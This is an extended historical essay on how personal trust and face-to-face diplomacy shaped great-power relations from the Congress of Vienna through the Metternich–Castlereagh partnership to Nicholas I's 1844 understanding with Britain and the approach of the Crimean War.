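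Castlereagh had judged his colleagues correctly. Liverpool ordered the ratification sent at once without calling a full cabinet, and Bathurst, who had written a memorandum in favour of a French alliance, sent formal approval on 18 January. Castlereagh argued that Britain could not have stayed out of a general war anyway, because it would have had to defend Hanover and the Low Countries. He disobeyed the letter of his instruction to serve its purpose, which was to avoid a war. If he had been wrong about Prussia, Britain would have had to fight.

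### Talleyrand at the table

Talleyrand gained most from the treaty in the short run. In October Castlereagh had told him bluntly that his conduct was alarming everyone and uniting them against France. Castlereagh had also asked Wellington, then ambassador in Paris, to complain to Talleyrand's government. This made Talleyrand more accommodating, but in November Castlereagh still kept his plans from him because Talleyrand "was not always discreet". Just before Christmas Talleyrand pressed for a three-power alliance, and Castlereagh refused because it might make war more likely.

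The Prussian threat changed Castlereagh's mind within about ten days. He now praised Talleyrand's conduct, but had hardly had time to form a new view of the man's character. He needed France, which had a large army and wanted to limit Prussia's gains. He expressed confidence in the "probity and honour" of Louis XVIII, whom he hardly knew, but as a precaution he wrote the French frontier into the treaty.

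Hardenberg soon dropped his objection to admitting Talleyrand, and the Committee of Five first met on 12 January 1815, less than ten months after the allies captured Paris.

### Did the treaty frighten Prussia?

The Prussians probably responded more to direct warnings than to the treaty, which was secret. Castlereagh had privately told Humboldt that Britain would resist Prussia's claim with its whole power, and that every party in Parliament would support this. The Prussians had begun to retreat before the treaty was signed, and on 2 January Castlereagh already understood that they meant to admit France. Only two days after the signing, he reported that the alarm of war was over. Having allies did, however, make it easier for Castlereagh and Metternich to stand firm.

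Tsar Alexander heard rumours of an alliance almost immediately. On 7 January he asked Castlereagh about it. Castlereagh did not feel authorised to admit that the treaty existed, but he did not want to lie outright. He replied that if the tsar kept to the peaceful principles he had just expressed, he had nothing to fear from the rumoured allies. Alexander did not press the point, and they moved on to the papers Castlereagh had brought, which showed how Prussia could recover its former size without taking all of Saxony. The tsar said he would be satisfied if Prussia was.

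### The division of Poland and Saxony

The bargaining lasted another month. Austria's generals now wanted to deny Prussia the Elbe fortress of Torgau. Castlereagh refused to support them because he would not risk peace over two or three hundred thousand people more or less. Hardenberg said he dared not go home without Leipzig. Castlereagh appealed to Frederick William, in what he called the most painful interview he had had on the Continent, but failed to persuade him.

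Castlereagh then asked Tsar Alexander for help. Alexander gave up Thorn and the land around it to Prussia, which in return accepted the loss of Leipzig. Castlereagh also made Hanover and the Netherlands reduce their claims so that Prussia could have more land in western Germany. By 6 February the powers had agreed on the main lines of the division.

| Territory | New ruler | People |
|---|---|---|
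| **Kingdom of Poland** | Alexander, as king | Just over 3 million |
| **Posen and Thorn** | Prussia | 800,000 |
| **Cracow** | None (a free city) | 90,000 |
| **Tarnopol district** | Austria, from Russia | 400,000 |
| **Northern Saxony** | Prussia | 850,000 |
| **The rest of Saxony** | Frederick Augustus | 1.2 million |

Alexander therefore kept more than three-quarters of the Duchy of Warsaw's population. Webster puts Prussia's share of Saxony at about two-fifths, which is right by population. Prussia took closer to three-fifths of the area, so other accounts give the larger figure.

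### Napoleon's copy of the treaty

According to a well-known story, Napoleon found the French copy of the treaty in Paris after returning from Elba and sent it to Alexander to split the allies. The tsar showed it to Metternich, told him never to speak of it again and threw it into the fire. If the story is true, it is a striking example of one statesman forgiving another.

The first half of the story is well supported. Castlereagh warned Wellington on 27 March that Napoleon probably knew of the treaty, and Webster accepts that Napoleon found it in the archives and sent it to the tsar. The scene with the fire seems to come from later recollections, which are weaker evidence for what the tsar said.

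Alexander can hardly have been surprised by the text of the treaty. Count Münster, the Hanoverian minister at Vienna, reported on 22 January that Castlereagh's answer had removed the tsar's suspicions, but Webster is certain that Alexander knew the three powers had made some treaty. The conversation of 7 January makes Webster's view much more likely than Münster's. Alexander continued to work with all three governments for months before he saw the text.

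Alexander also had little choice by then, because punishing Austria and Britain would have helped Napoleon. Napoleon entered Paris on 20 March, and the four allies renewed the Treaty of Chaumont against him on the 25th, almost certainly before a copy of the secret treaty reached Vienna. Alexander may also have forgiven some of the signatories less than others. In mid-April the British envoy Lord Clancarty found him very hostile to the Bourbons, though Alexander had never been fond of them.

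### Trust, talk and force

Personal trust did not govern the crisis. Austria and Britain did not accept Alexander's assurances about Poland, and the ministers revealed one another's secrets. The statesmen's experience of one another mostly taught them caution, and Castlereagh was most effective when he told people what they would lose.

Personal loyalty does explain one important step, however. Frederick William disliked the tsar's Polish plan, and his chancellor, Hardenberg, was ready to oppose it, but the king abandoned the joint resistance because Alexander demanded it. The king also had some interest in complying, since Russia was occupying Saxony and supported his claim to it. But Hardenberg knew that too, and had judged resistance worth the risk once Austria and Britain promised him Saxony. So the strongest personal tie at the congress probably did change Prussia's policy, which broke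 up the compromise and set Prussia and Austria against each other.

Easy communication could be expected to clear up misunderstandings quickly but not to change what each side wanted, and the crisis fits this fairly well. By mid-October everyone understood the tsar's position and Alexander had heard the main objections to it, yet the quarrel went on because it was about land. Talk became useful once Prussia had dropped its demand for the whole of Saxony, because Castlereagh could then carry offers between the parties and arrange the exchange of Thorn for Leipzig within weeks. On 4 January, when the cabinet wanted Wellington to replace him, Castlereagh replied that even Wellington could not immediately take over the "habits of confidential intercourse" that Castlereagh had built up with the other ministers. He obviously wanted to stay, but the next month's work supports his claim.

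The balance of force best explains the outcome. Alexander had an army in Poland that nobody was willing to fight, and he kept most of the country. Prussia also had an army in Saxony, but it gave way because Austria, Britain, France and several German states opposed it and its ally Alexander had already secured what he wanted. Force explains less well why the tsar handed over Tarnopol and Thorn when he might have kept both, although these were small concessions for a ruler who wanted the rest of his gains recognised.

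Historians disagree about how much of this was new. Heinz Duchhardt, a German historian of the congress, regards the crisis as ordinary power politics. Paul Schroeder sees statesmen learning restraint in these years, though he too considers Alexander's character an insufficient safeguard. The threats, troop movements and secret alliance support Duchhardt, since all were familiar to eighteenth-century ministers.

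The best evidence for Schroeder comes from the last month of the crisis. Prussia was backing down, and Castlereagh could have helped Austria strip it of the Elbe fortresses, but he restrained Austria instead. This was moderation, but it also suited his plan for a strong Prussia between France and Russia. A minister pursuing the balance of power could have done the same without having changed his principles, so Duchhardt's explanation is enough for this crisis.

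## Metternich, Castlereagh and the congresses from 1818 to 1822

People who credit personal trust with holding the Concert together usually mean the trust between Metternich and Castlereagh. The two men worked together from January 1814 until Castlereagh's death in August 1822, despite a quarrel over Saxony and a later public dispute about revolutions. Because the partnership ended so suddenly, historians can compare British policy with and without Castlereagh.

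### How the two men judged each other

Metternich liked Castlereagh at once. After their first talks in January 1814, he wrote that he could not praise him enough and had found no point on which they differed. He was partly praising Castlereagh for agreeing with Austria, but a month later he received the furious letter about lowering the terms to Napoleon. Castlereagh was a good deal cooler about Metternich that winter, judging him a born temporiser who still got business done.

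In a private letter after Castlereagh's suicide, Metternich called him irreplaceable, above all to Metternich himself. He wrote that Castlereagh had been the only man in Britain with experience of foreign affairs and had learned to understand him, and that it would be years before anyone else reached the same degree of confidence. Metternich was upset, and vain enough to think that being understood mattered most, but he was describing something specific, a colleague to whom he did not have to explain himself. That is closer to easy communication than to faith in someone's character, though eight years of dealings had probably produced some of both.

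In his chapter for *The Cambridge History of British Foreign Policy* (Ward and Gooch, 1923), the historian Walter Alison Phillips contrasts Metternich's "unblushing chicanery" with Castlereagh's "transparent honesty". Phillips had spent years defending Castlereagh's reputation, so the contrast is probably too sharp. But foreign diplomats did like Castlereagh. Richard Rush, the American minister in London, wrote that none of his fellow diplomats at the funeral could look at the coffin without remembering some kindness. Castlereagh was evidently pleasant to nearly everyone, including the envoys of governments he opposed.

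Metternich's main complaint was that the British in general read a treaty like a civil contract, while the Russians took its spirit as their guide. His worst disagreement with Castlereagh was over how to read a treaty.

### Aix-la-Chapelle and the return of France

The congress at Aix-la-Chapelle opened around the start of October 1818. At the first session the allies agreed to withdraw their army from France, and the last troops had left by the end of November.

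France had to meet conditions before the other powers would take it back. One was payment of the indemnity, and France had paid every instalment on time. Of the original 700 million francs, 332 million were still outstanding, and the allies settled for 265 million, with 100 million in French government bonds and the rest in instalments through foreign banks. The allies also had to believe that Louis XVIII could keep his throne without foreign soldiers, and Wellington advised them to withdraw their troops.

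There was also a legal difficulty, since France could hardly join the Quadruple Alliance, which was directed against it. On 15 November the four allies therefore renewed the alliance in a secret protocol, in case France had another revolution, and invited France to join a public declaration that the five powers would work together for peace. As a courtesy, they showed the protocol in confidence to Richelieu, the French prime minister.

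Castlereagh was delighted with the congress. He told Liverpool that such meetings gave the great powers "the efficiency and almost the simplicity of a single State". The ministers dealt with a very wide range of business, from Napoleon's treatment on St Helena to the complaints of the people of Monaco against their prince. But even at this high point of the Concert, talking face to face worked best when the great powers had little to lose. The ministers refused to let the elector of Hesse call himself a king, and they ordered the king of Sweden to carry out a treaty with Denmark. They got nowhere on the slave trade, because the other powers would not let the British navy search their ships. They also failed to agree on action against the North African corsairs, because it would have brought a Russian squadron into the Mediterranean, which the British did not want.

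Castlereagh apparently won one argument in person. Spain's American colonies were in revolt, and he suspected that Tsar Alexander wanted to offer the rebels terms and help Spain crush them if they refused. Phillips (1914), in *The Confederation of Europe*, says that Castlereagh converted the tsar to non-intervention in a private interview at Aix. The powers agreed not to use force. Castlereagh may not have had to argue hard, however, because the French government already thought reconquest impracticable, and Spain then rejected mediation by a conference from which the powers had excluded it.

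Alexander had a much larger plan for a union in which all the states that had signed the Vienna treaties would guarantee one another's territory and governments. The British rejected it. In a letter that The Spectator printed in 1853, Liverpool told Castlereagh during the congress that the Russians must be made to feel "that we have a Parliament and a public to which we are responsible". Castlereagh was then at his most enthusiastic about congresses, but Canning, who was in the cabinet, objected even to regular meetings of the four allies because he thought they would draw Britain into every continental dispute.

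### Spain, Naples and the State Paper of May 1820

In early 1820 a military revolt in Spain forced King Ferdinand VII to accept the liberal constitution of 1812. Alexander proposed that the allies intervene. Britain opposed this, and so did Austria and France, because his plan would have sent a huge Russian army across the Habsburg lands into southern France.

Castlereagh set out the British position in a State Paper that the cabinet approved on 5 May, less than two years after Aix. In the extracts in *British Foreign Policy 1815-65*, he described the Alliance as a union to free Europe from French military rule and then to protect the territorial settlement. It "never was however intended as an Union for the Government of the World". Britain would act when real danger threatened Europe, he wrote, but a country with its kind of government could not act on "abstract and speculative Principles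 of Precaution". In the version that the government later gave to Parliament, printed in Hansard, he also advised the allies to avoid any meeting of sovereigns over Spain, because it might alarm the Spaniards.

Castlereagh was also thinking about opinion at home. In February he had warned his half-brother, Lord Stewart, the ambassador in Vienna, that the allies would deceive themselves if they thought Britain could act with them for six months "unless the mind of the nation was in the cause". He blamed Pitt for having gone to war with revolutionary France without making sure of public support.

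Naples was a harder case for the partnership. In July 1820 another military revolt imposed the Spanish constitution there, which endangered Austria's control of Italy. King Ferdinand had promised Austria in a secret treaty of 1815 not to make such a change. Castlereagh disliked the revolution and thought Austria had every right to suppress it alone.

The offer was generous, but it was not what Metternich needed. The rebels were claiming that Tsar Alexander sympathised with them, and Russian agents had in fact encouraged Italian liberals. Metternich wanted the tsar to disown the revolution publicly, which Alexander would do only as part of a general policy against revolutions. When Metternich asked the allies at least to refuse recognition to the new government, Castlereagh replied that this would amount to a hostile league and would make Britain a party to the war. Metternich chose the public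 support of his rival Alexander over the quiet consent of his friend Castlereagh.

Castlereagh warned the Austrian ambassador that if the other members stretched the Alliance to cover everything "present and future, foreseen and unforeseen", it might move away from Britain without Britain having left it.

### Troppau, Laibach and the British protest

The congress met at Troppau, in Austrian Silesia, in October 1820. Britain and France sent only observers, and Stewart was the British one. Metternich had long private talks with Alexander, who renounced his earlier liberalism. News that a Russian guards regiment had mutinied then frightened the tsar further.

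On 19 November Austria, Prussia and Russia drew up the Troppau Protocol. It excluded from the European alliance any state that had changed its government through revolution, if the results threatened other states. If the danger was immediate, the powers would bring the excluded state back "by peaceful means, or if need be by arms". They signed without showing the text to Stewart or the French. After Stewart objected, they withdrew their signatures and called the document a draft.

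Castlereagh answered in a long dispatch of 16 December, which survives with Gentz's minutes of the conference, *Troppau Prot 7*. He argued that the treaty of 1815 concerned France, which had just fought all of Europe, and gave the allies no authority over anybody else. He asked whether the great powers would open their own territories to one another on the same terms, with the government that sent the army deciding when intervention was necessary. In Britain, he wrote, the king could not lawfully bring in foreign troops without Parliament's consent, and a minister who advised him to accept such a rule would deserve punishment. He also thought that an alliance could not guarantee a monarch's throne without claiming the right to judge how that monarch governed. He warned that the threat of invasion might drive the new constitutional governments towards republicanism.

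Castlereagh accepted that a state could intervene in self-defence against a danger next door, provided that it first explained its aims to the allies and showed that it wanted no territory. He objected to turning this emergency right into a standing rule, with the Alliance acting as "a General European Police".

At first the governments argued in confidence. Then the three eastern courts told their diplomats in a circular that they expected Britain and France to agree with them. Castlereagh replied with his own circular on 19 January 1821 and laid it before Parliament two weeks later. In it (printed in Hansard as *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts*), he rejects their reading of the treaties but praises their "purity of intention". He adds that the dispute will not affect the harmony of the Alliance on any other subject.

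By then the congress had moved to Laibach (now Ljubljana). When Stewart read out his government's objections, Metternich exclaimed that the British would have done better to stay away. Stewart retorted that they would have stayed away if the others had not implored them to come. In March 1821 an Austrian army restored King Ferdinand's absolute rule, and Stewart reported that the three courts had "hermetically sealed their treaty before Europe".

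Metternich and Castlereagh had known each other for seven years, and each understood what the other wanted. They still could not agree, because Castlereagh had to answer to Parliament and Metternich needed Alexander's support. Their friendship may have limited the damage, since Castlereagh attacked the principle but did not oppose Austria's use of its army. In the House of Commons in February, he even defended Austria's freedom to act. But Britain had no objection to Austrian predominance in Italy, so a foreign secretary who had never met Metternich could easily have done the same.

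### The Greek revolt and the meeting at Hanover

The best case for the partnership comes from the autumn of 1821, when Russia came close to war with the Ottoman Empire.

In March Alexander Ypsilanti, a Greek general in Russian service, had invaded the Ottoman province of Moldavia and announced that a great power supported him. The tsar heard the news at Laibach and, with Metternich at his side, disowned Ypsilanti. A far more serious revolt then broke out in the Morea, the southern peninsula of Greece. The Ottoman government executed the Orthodox patriarch of Constantinople, impounded Greek ships sailing under the Russian flag and kept troops in the Danubian principalities in breach of its treaty with Russia. The Russian ambassador left Constantinople. Many Russians wanted a war to save their fellow Christians, and the tsar's discontented army would have welcomed one.

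Austria and Britain both wanted to keep the Ottoman Empire intact. In July Castlereagh wrote directly to Alexander to urge restraint, and in October he accompanied George IV to Hanover, where he could meet Metternich. Sir Robert Gordon, who had represented Britain at Laibach, worried about how the meeting would look. Castlereagh admitted that for an ordinary question it might cause "more noise and jealousy than was worth encountering", but he considered Turkey a practical matter of the greatest importance. Metternich also used the trip to see Dorothea Lieven.

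The two ministers agreed on these points:

- They would work for peace on the basis of existing treaties.
- They would press the Ottoman government to meet its treaty obligations, which would deprive Russia of its best excuse for war.
- They would refuse to discuss what their governments would do if war came.
- They would remind Alexander of his own promises never to act apart from the Alliance.

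Alexander had spent a year insisting that the powers must help lawful rulers against rebels, and the sultan was a lawful ruler. Metternich made this clever argument in a secret memorandum on 22 October. Six days later Castlereagh wrote in similar terms to Sir Charles Bagot, the British ambassador in St Petersburg, for use with the tsar. He expressed warm sympathy for the Greeks but said he could not risk the peace of Europe for them. He described Turkey as part of a state of Europe under the "provident care and anxious protection of the general Alliance".

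This was very nearly the doctrine that Castlereagh had spent the previous winter attacking. In his 1914 lectures, Phillips thought that it came close to accepting a universal guarantee "at whatever cost of consistency". He was more lenient in his later chapter for Ward and Gooch, where he pointed out that Castlereagh had carefully avoided the word "guarantee". The sentence was still somewhat risky for Castlereagh, because the eastern powers could have quoted it back at him over Spain. He may have been counting on Metternich not to do so, though the careful wording suggests that his confidence was limited.

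### What stopped the tsar

Alexander did not go to war. He agreed to send representatives to a conference at Vienna in September 1822, before the next full congress, at Verona. The joint pressure after Hanover probably helped, but he had several other reasons to hold back.

Alexander believed in his own principles at least enough to be embarrassed by the idea of a war for the Greeks, which would have wrecked the system of collective action that he considered his life's work. The war might also have spread, and Phillips thinks that Alexander's awareness of this danger alone would have inclined him towards a European view of the question. His advisers were divided. Capodistrias, a Greek himself, wanted Russia to intervene. In October 1821 Metternich wrote that the tsar and Capodistrias were like "two hostile Powers", held together by little but a shared lack of energy.

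Alexander also took months to make up his mind. Early in 1822 he sent a special envoy, Dmitri Tatishchev, to negotiate in Vienna. In the *Memoirs of Prince Metternich*, edited by his son, the papers that follow are headed "Victory of the Austrian over the Russian Cabinet". That year the Turks began to withdraw from the principalities, and Capodistrias went into retirement. The meeting at Hanover was therefore one step in a campaign that began at Laibach, where the tsar's presence was partly luck, and ended the following summer.

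The Ottoman ministers had little trust in anyone's judgment of Alexander's character. When the Austrian envoy in Constantinople assured the foreign minister that the tsar had shown peaceful intentions at Laibach, the minister answered, "It may be so, but he has 100,000 men concentrated on the frontier."

The Hanover meeting is weaker evidence of personal trust than it looks. Austria and Britain wanted the same thing from the tsar, and neither stood to lose anything if the other was insincere about its motives. Their ambassadors in St Petersburg could have delivered matching messages without a meeting. But the two ministers had publicly contradicted each other over Naples only nine months earlier, and they put this aside and agreed on a common argument within a few days. Ministers who did not know each other might have taken all autumn to find out whether that quarrel still mattered.

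### Castlereagh's death and Canning's succession

Castlereagh meant to attend the Vienna conference himself. But by the summer of 1822 he was exhausted from running the Foreign Office and leading the House of Commons, ill with gout, and suffering a mental breakdown. On 12 August he killed himself with a penknife. Canning, with whom he had once fought a duel, succeeded him in September.

Castlereagh's death was unrelated to any shift in Austrian or British interests, so the change of minister is a natural experiment. If his understanding with Metternich had been keeping Britain in the Concert, British policy should have changed after he died.

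We can see unusually clearly what Castlereagh would have done, at least at first, because he had written the instructions for his own journey. The government gave them unaltered to Wellington, who went in his place.

| | Castlereagh's policy by August 1822 | What Canning did |
|---|---|---|
| **Revolution in Spain** | "Rigid abstinence" from interference | Refused to take part in intervention, more bluntly |
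| **Spanish colonies** | Trade with them as independent in fact; send diplomatic agents in time; seek the allies' agreement but keep a free hand | Sent consuls in 1823 and recognised three republics from the end of 1824, without the allies |
| **Greece** | Stay neutral, but perhaps treat the Greeks as a belligerent state | Recognised them as belligerents in 1823 and made an agreement with Russia in 1826 |
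| **Congresses** | Attend for the sake of Turkey; stay out of Italian affairs | Let Wellington attend Verona, then avoided later congresses |
| **Metternich** | A private understanding | Open dislike on both sides |
| **Public opinion** | Explain as much as diplomacy allows | Appeal to it openly, in speeches and published dispatches |

Canning mostly continued Castlereagh's policies on Spain, its colonies and Greece, but took them further and faster. The reasons were largely domestic. British merchants had built up a trade with the former colonies that no government was likely to give up. Liberal opinion was reviving, and few voters wanted to pay taxes to help foreign kings. Castlereagh's instructions even imply that, without the Turkish crisis, Britain would have sent no plenipotentiary in 1822, just as it had sent none to Troppau and Laibach.

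The larger changes were in how the two governments dealt with each other. Canning had never worked with the continental ministers and saw little value in doing so. He was pleased when the allies fell out, writing to Bagot in January 1823, "Every nation for itself, and God for us all." Metternich called him a "malevolent meteor".

### Verona

The congress opened at Verona on 20 October 1822 and spent most of its time on Spain. The French foreign minister, Montmorency, asked the other powers what support they would give if France found itself at war there. Austria, Prussia and Russia were willing to withdraw their ambassadors from Madrid and give France moral support. On 30 October Wellington announced that Britain would take no part. At a later meeting, according to the minutes (*Verona I 16*), he gave his separate view of the instructions that the other four courts were sending to Madrid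 and promised to put it in writing. In April 1823 a French army invaded Spain and restored Ferdinand's absolute power. Britain protested but stayed neutral.

Steinel and Galgano (2023), in *Great Britain Withdraws from the Concert of Europe*, treat Wellington's refusal as practically the moment of withdrawal. They stress that Canning, unlike Castlereagh, had not helped to make the peace, and that he put national interests before any international consideration. Phillips argues that Castlereagh's policy would probably have differed from Canning's only in its more conciliatory manner. Phillips had a motive for this argument, since he was defending Castlereagh against the charge of being a tool of the Holy Alliance. On Spain, however, the instructions show that Castlereagh would also have refused.

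Castlereagh might still have got a better result than Wellington. Metternich did not much want a French army in Spain, and Castlereagh could have spent September in Vienna working out a common position with him before the French asked their questions. Wellington arrived only at the end of the month, with Castlereagh's instructions and a new foreign secretary in London. A personal understanding could have mattered most at this point, but nobody can know whether it would have. Metternich still needed Alexander, who was keener on intervention than anyone, and the same need had decided his choice over Naples.

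### Why the case cannot settle the matter

The break at Verona does not show whether Castlereagh's friendship with Metternich had mattered a great deal or hardly at all, because several things changed at about the same time. In the summer and autumn of 1822, Castlereagh died, Capodistrias left the tsar's side, and the French government moved towards war in Spain. British policy had also been drifting away from the Alliance since at least 1820, while Castlereagh was alive and on good terms with Metternich.

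Turkey is a somewhat better test of whether cooperation between Austria and Britain depended on Metternich and Castlereagh, because the two countries still wanted the same thing there after Castlereagh's death. If their cooperation had depended on the two men, it should have collapsed at once. Instead, the Vienna conference dealt with the Turkish question in September 1822 much as Austria wished, and with surprising ease. Phillips attributes this mainly to the departure of Capodistrias, which left Metternich as the tsar's principal adviser. The worked example assumed that an understanding ends when one of its makers goes, but this one continued for a time without Castlereagh.

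Cooperation over Turkey later failed, when Canning made an agreement with Russia in 1826 that excluded Austria. Believers in the partnership could reasonably argue that Castlereagh would never have treated Metternich that way, but by 1826 an Egyptian army was fighting the Greeks in the Morea, British sympathy for the Greeks had grown much stronger, and Alexander was dead. Castlereagh himself had written in 1822 that it might become difficult to deny a Greek government belligerent rights.

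## Nesselrode, Nicholas I and the personal understandings before the Crimean War

Metternich and Nesselrode had worked together since 1813, but Canning's agreement with Russia in 1826 put them on opposite sides. In 1828 Tsar Nicholas I, who had succeeded his brother Alexander, went to war with the Ottoman Empire against Austria's wishes. The two ministers' long acquaintance did not prevent the breach, but both were still in office in 1833, when Austria and Russia again shared a goal.

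### Münchengrätz

Mehmet Ali, the Ottoman governor of Egypt, had rebelled, taken Syria and sent his army towards Constantinople. The sultan appealed to Nicholas, who landed troops near the city in April 1833 and in July concluded an alliance with the Ottomans at Unkiar-Skelessi. The encyclopedia entry *Unkiar-Skelessi, Treaty of* describes Nicholas's aim as keeping a weak but unified neighbour on Russia's southern flank. Metternich also wanted a weak but intact Ottoman Empire, though not one that depended on Russia alone.

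In September Nicholas met Emperor Francis at Münchengrätz in Bohemia, and Metternich and Nesselrode negotiated a convention. McDonald, in *Münchengrätz, Treaty of*, sets out its terms:

- The two empires would preserve the Ottoman Empire and act in union on Turkish affairs.
- They would not recognise a regency or a new dynasty there.
- Under a first secret article, they would keep Mehmet Ali out of the sultan's European provinces.
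- Under a second, they would act in concert on whatever replaced the Ottoman Empire if it collapsed.

The agreement ended the quarrel over Greece and gave Metternich some control over what Russia did next. Knowing each other well probably helped the two ministers draft it, but they had known each other just as well in 1826. The difference was that both courts now feared Mehmet Ali. They also signed a text, so each knew what the other had promised.

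Metternich urged publication, but the terms stayed secret, and Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, believed the two empires had agreed to partition Turkey.

### The tsar in England

Nicholas later tried to bring Britain into the same arrangement. He visited England in June 1844, after several months of negotiation, according to Lincoln's *The Emperor Nicholas I in England*. He discussed the Ottoman Empire with the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, the Duke of Wellington, and the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, who had been an ambassador at allied headquarters in 1813. Nesselrode followed him to England and wrote up the conversations. Nesselrode was about to leave by 27 August, when the *Letter from Lord Aberdeen to Prince Albert* discussed his farewell visit to the queen.

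According to *Count Nesselrode's Memorandum of 1844*, Russia and Britain would preserve the Ottoman Empire for as long as possible. If they foresaw its fall, they would agree beforehand on a new order that protected their own security, their treaty rights and the balance of power. This closely resembles the second secret article of Münchengrätz. Nesselrode called the result an "eventual engagement" to consult before acting, and he expected France to go along once the others had agreed.

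The memorandum also advised the great powers on handling the sultan. If he failed in his obligations to one of them, the others should tell him so and not shield him. But they should also disturb him as little as possible, and make any protests unanimously and without dictating to him. In a later dispute, a Russian could quote the first piece of advice as a promise of support, while a British minister could quote the second as a promise of restraint.

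### Who knew, and who was bound

The Earl of Malmesbury, foreign secretary for most of 1852, wrote in *Memoirs of an Ex-Minister* that Peel, Wellington and Aberdeen had signed the paper, and that it supported Russia's protection of the Orthodox religion and the holy shrines. He was probably wrong about the signatures, and the printed text does not mention the shrines. Aberdeen told the House of Lords in March 1854 that the communications had been verbal (Hansard), and a later government reported finding no trace of a signed agreement in the Foreign Office archives (Hansard, 1902).

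A copy of the memorandum survives in Aberdeen's papers, now in the British Library, along with his "private" correspondence with Nesselrode from 1844 and 1845. *The secret Anglo-Russian agreement of 1844 and its role in the diplomacy*, a thesis at Sam Houston State University, holds that an exchange of letters that winter confirmed the understanding. According to the thesis, at least five leading British statesmen knew of the memorandum between 1846 and 1853, and none repudiated it.

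Hints from the Russian ambassador, Baron Brunnow, at first baffled Malmesbury. Brunnow retracted them when he saw that Malmesbury either did not know of the paper or wished to ignore it. Aberdeen said in 1854 that he had not seen it for ten years. According to Hansard, Lord John Russell, by then leader of the Commons, told members that ministers had not looked at it lately.

The understanding may have bound Aberdeen's conscience, but no cabinet had adopted it and no minister had put it before Parliament, so the governments that followed Peel's fall in 1846 owed Russia nothing under it. Temperley and Penson, in *Palmerston, Russell, Clarendon, 1841–53*, write that Nicholas used conversations to seek "results which only decisions of the Cabinet or of Parliament could give". In 1841 Palmerston had warned the Russians that Britain did not usually make engagements about events that had not happened.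 Temperley and Penson think the Crimean War might have been avoided if Nicholas had listened.

Later ministers had little reason to raise the matter, since disowning a private conversation would have offended the tsar for no obvious gain. Nicholas could take their silence for consent. The Royal Archives' *Copy letter from Count Nesselrode to Lord Aberdeen*, dated January 1848, shows that Nesselrode also kept in touch with Aberdeen while Aberdeen was out of office.

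### The conversations with Seymour

Aberdeen became prime minister in December 1852. Peel and Wellington were dead, so he was the only survivor of the three men who had talked with Nicholas. But he led a coalition, with Russell as foreign secretary for the first two months and Palmerston as home secretary.

France and Russia were then quarrelling over the Holy Places, the Christian shrines in Palestine. Napoleon III had pressed the sultan to favour Catholic monks over Orthodox ones. Nicholas wanted to reverse this and gain formal recognition of his right to protect the sultan's millions of Orthodox subjects.

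Malmesbury noticed that the tsar's talks with the British envoy, Sir Hamilton Seymour, began only after Aberdeen's party replaced his own. Malmesbury had a grudge, but he was right about the timing. On 9 January 1853 Nicholas told Seymour how pleased he was with the new government and sent his regards to Aberdeen, whom he had known for nearly forty years. He then described Turkey as "a very sick man". Five days later he said he wished to speak as a friend and a gentleman, and that if he and England agreed, he did not care what anyone else thought. He said he would neither let Britain take Constantinople nor take it as owner himself, though he might have to occupy it as a trustee.

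The dispatches in The Spectator's *Secret Correspondence of the Emperor of Russia with the British Government* show how hard Seymour found it to judge Nicholas I. He wrote that if "words, tone, and manner" were any guide, the tsar meant to act fairly and openly, but he had also noticed that Russia's military measures did not quite match the tsar's assurances.

On 20 February Nicholas said he could settle everything in ten minutes with Aberdeen, "who has full confidence in me, as I have in him". He wanted a general understanding between gentlemen, not a treaty. Seymour became more suspicious, because he thought a ruler who insisted so stubbornly that his neighbour would soon fall must have decided that the time for it had come. The next day Nicholas said he would not object if Britain took Egypt and Crete. He probably thought this was candour, but Seymour did not want to seem "caught by this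 sort of overture".

The British answers lost some of their reservations when the Russians wrote them down:

| | What the British said | How the Russians recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| **1844** | Ministers exchanged views in conversation | An "eventual engagement" to agree on a common course |
| **February to March 1853** | No agreement about Turkey's fall without "previous communication" with the tsar | No arrangement without "a previous understanding" with him |
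| **March to April 1853** | Agreement on several outcomes to avoid, but no part in any secret understanding | Views on what to avoid "entirely coincide" |

The British refused Nicholas courteously, and he seems to have paid more attention to their compliments than to the refusal. Russell's reply of 9 February praised the tsar's moderation and described his protection of Ottoman Christians as "prescribed by duty and sanctioned by treaty", which came close to conceding the right Nicholas was about to demand. Russell's successor, Lord Clarendon, wrote that the tsar's word would be preferable to any convention.

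### Confidence without commitment

A promise commits a government if breaking it would have consequences, such as a defeat in Parliament or a public quarrel with an ally. Britain risked little of this kind by breaking the understanding of 1844, because so few people knew about it. Secrecy also kept the tsar's misreading of it from being corrected. If he had published his version, Palmerston and the French would have objected, and he would have learned where Britain stood. Instead, the private assurance made Nicholas surer of what Britain would do, although it left Britain as free to act as before.

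Suppose that pressing the sultan hard is a gain of 3 for the tsar if Britain stays out and a loss of 6 if Britain fights, while leaving the sultan alone is worth nothing. He should press only if he thinks Britain is more than two-thirds likely to stay out. If the true chance is 60 per cent, pressing loses him 0.6 on average. But if a friendly talk raises his estimate to 80 per cent without changing what Britain will do, he expects to gain 1.2. Extra confidence can help both sides choose restraint in an assurance problem, but here it leads the tsar to underestimate the danger of pressing the sultan.

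The thesis on the 1844 agreement argues that the agreement led Nicholas to take a bolder line with Turkey than he otherwise would have. The dates support part of the argument. When Nicholas heard Russell's reply on 21 February, he remarked that he had sent the sultan an ambassador when he might have sent an army. Prince Menshikov was already on his way to Constantinople, so Russell's careless phrases cannot have prompted the mission. The memory of 1844 and Aberdeen's return could have encouraged it, but so could other things the thesis lists: Britain was strengthening its coast against France, the English press was attacking Napoleon III, and Brunnow reported that Aberdeen held the Turkish government in contempt.

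Trust misled London as well. On 25 April Clarendon expressed "perfect confidence" in the tsar. A month later, after Menshikov had broken off relations with the Ottoman government, Malmesbury complained that Aberdeen still refused to believe Russia intended aggression. Malmesbury was Aberdeen's opponent, but if he was right, Aberdeen's faith in Nicholas delayed the blunt warning the tsar needed. The Spectator reported that by 28 December Clarendon was telling Brunnow he believed the tsar had decided on war.

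In March 1854 the official St Petersburg newspaper protested that Britain, which had known the emperor's character for so long, had less reason than anyone to suspect him. It cited the confidential talks as proof of his good faith. The British government responded by publishing them, including the offer of Egypt.

### Nesselrode's advice

Nesselrode, the last of the leading Vienna ministers still in office, wanted to leave Turkey alone. Seymour, a British diplomat, described him as always in favour of moderation. When Seymour told the tsar that Britain wanted to keep Turkey where it was and stop its condition from getting worse, Nicholas replied, "that is what the Chancellor is perpetually telling me." Seymour is the source for both remarks and was glad of an ally at court, but he had little reason to invent the tsar's reply.

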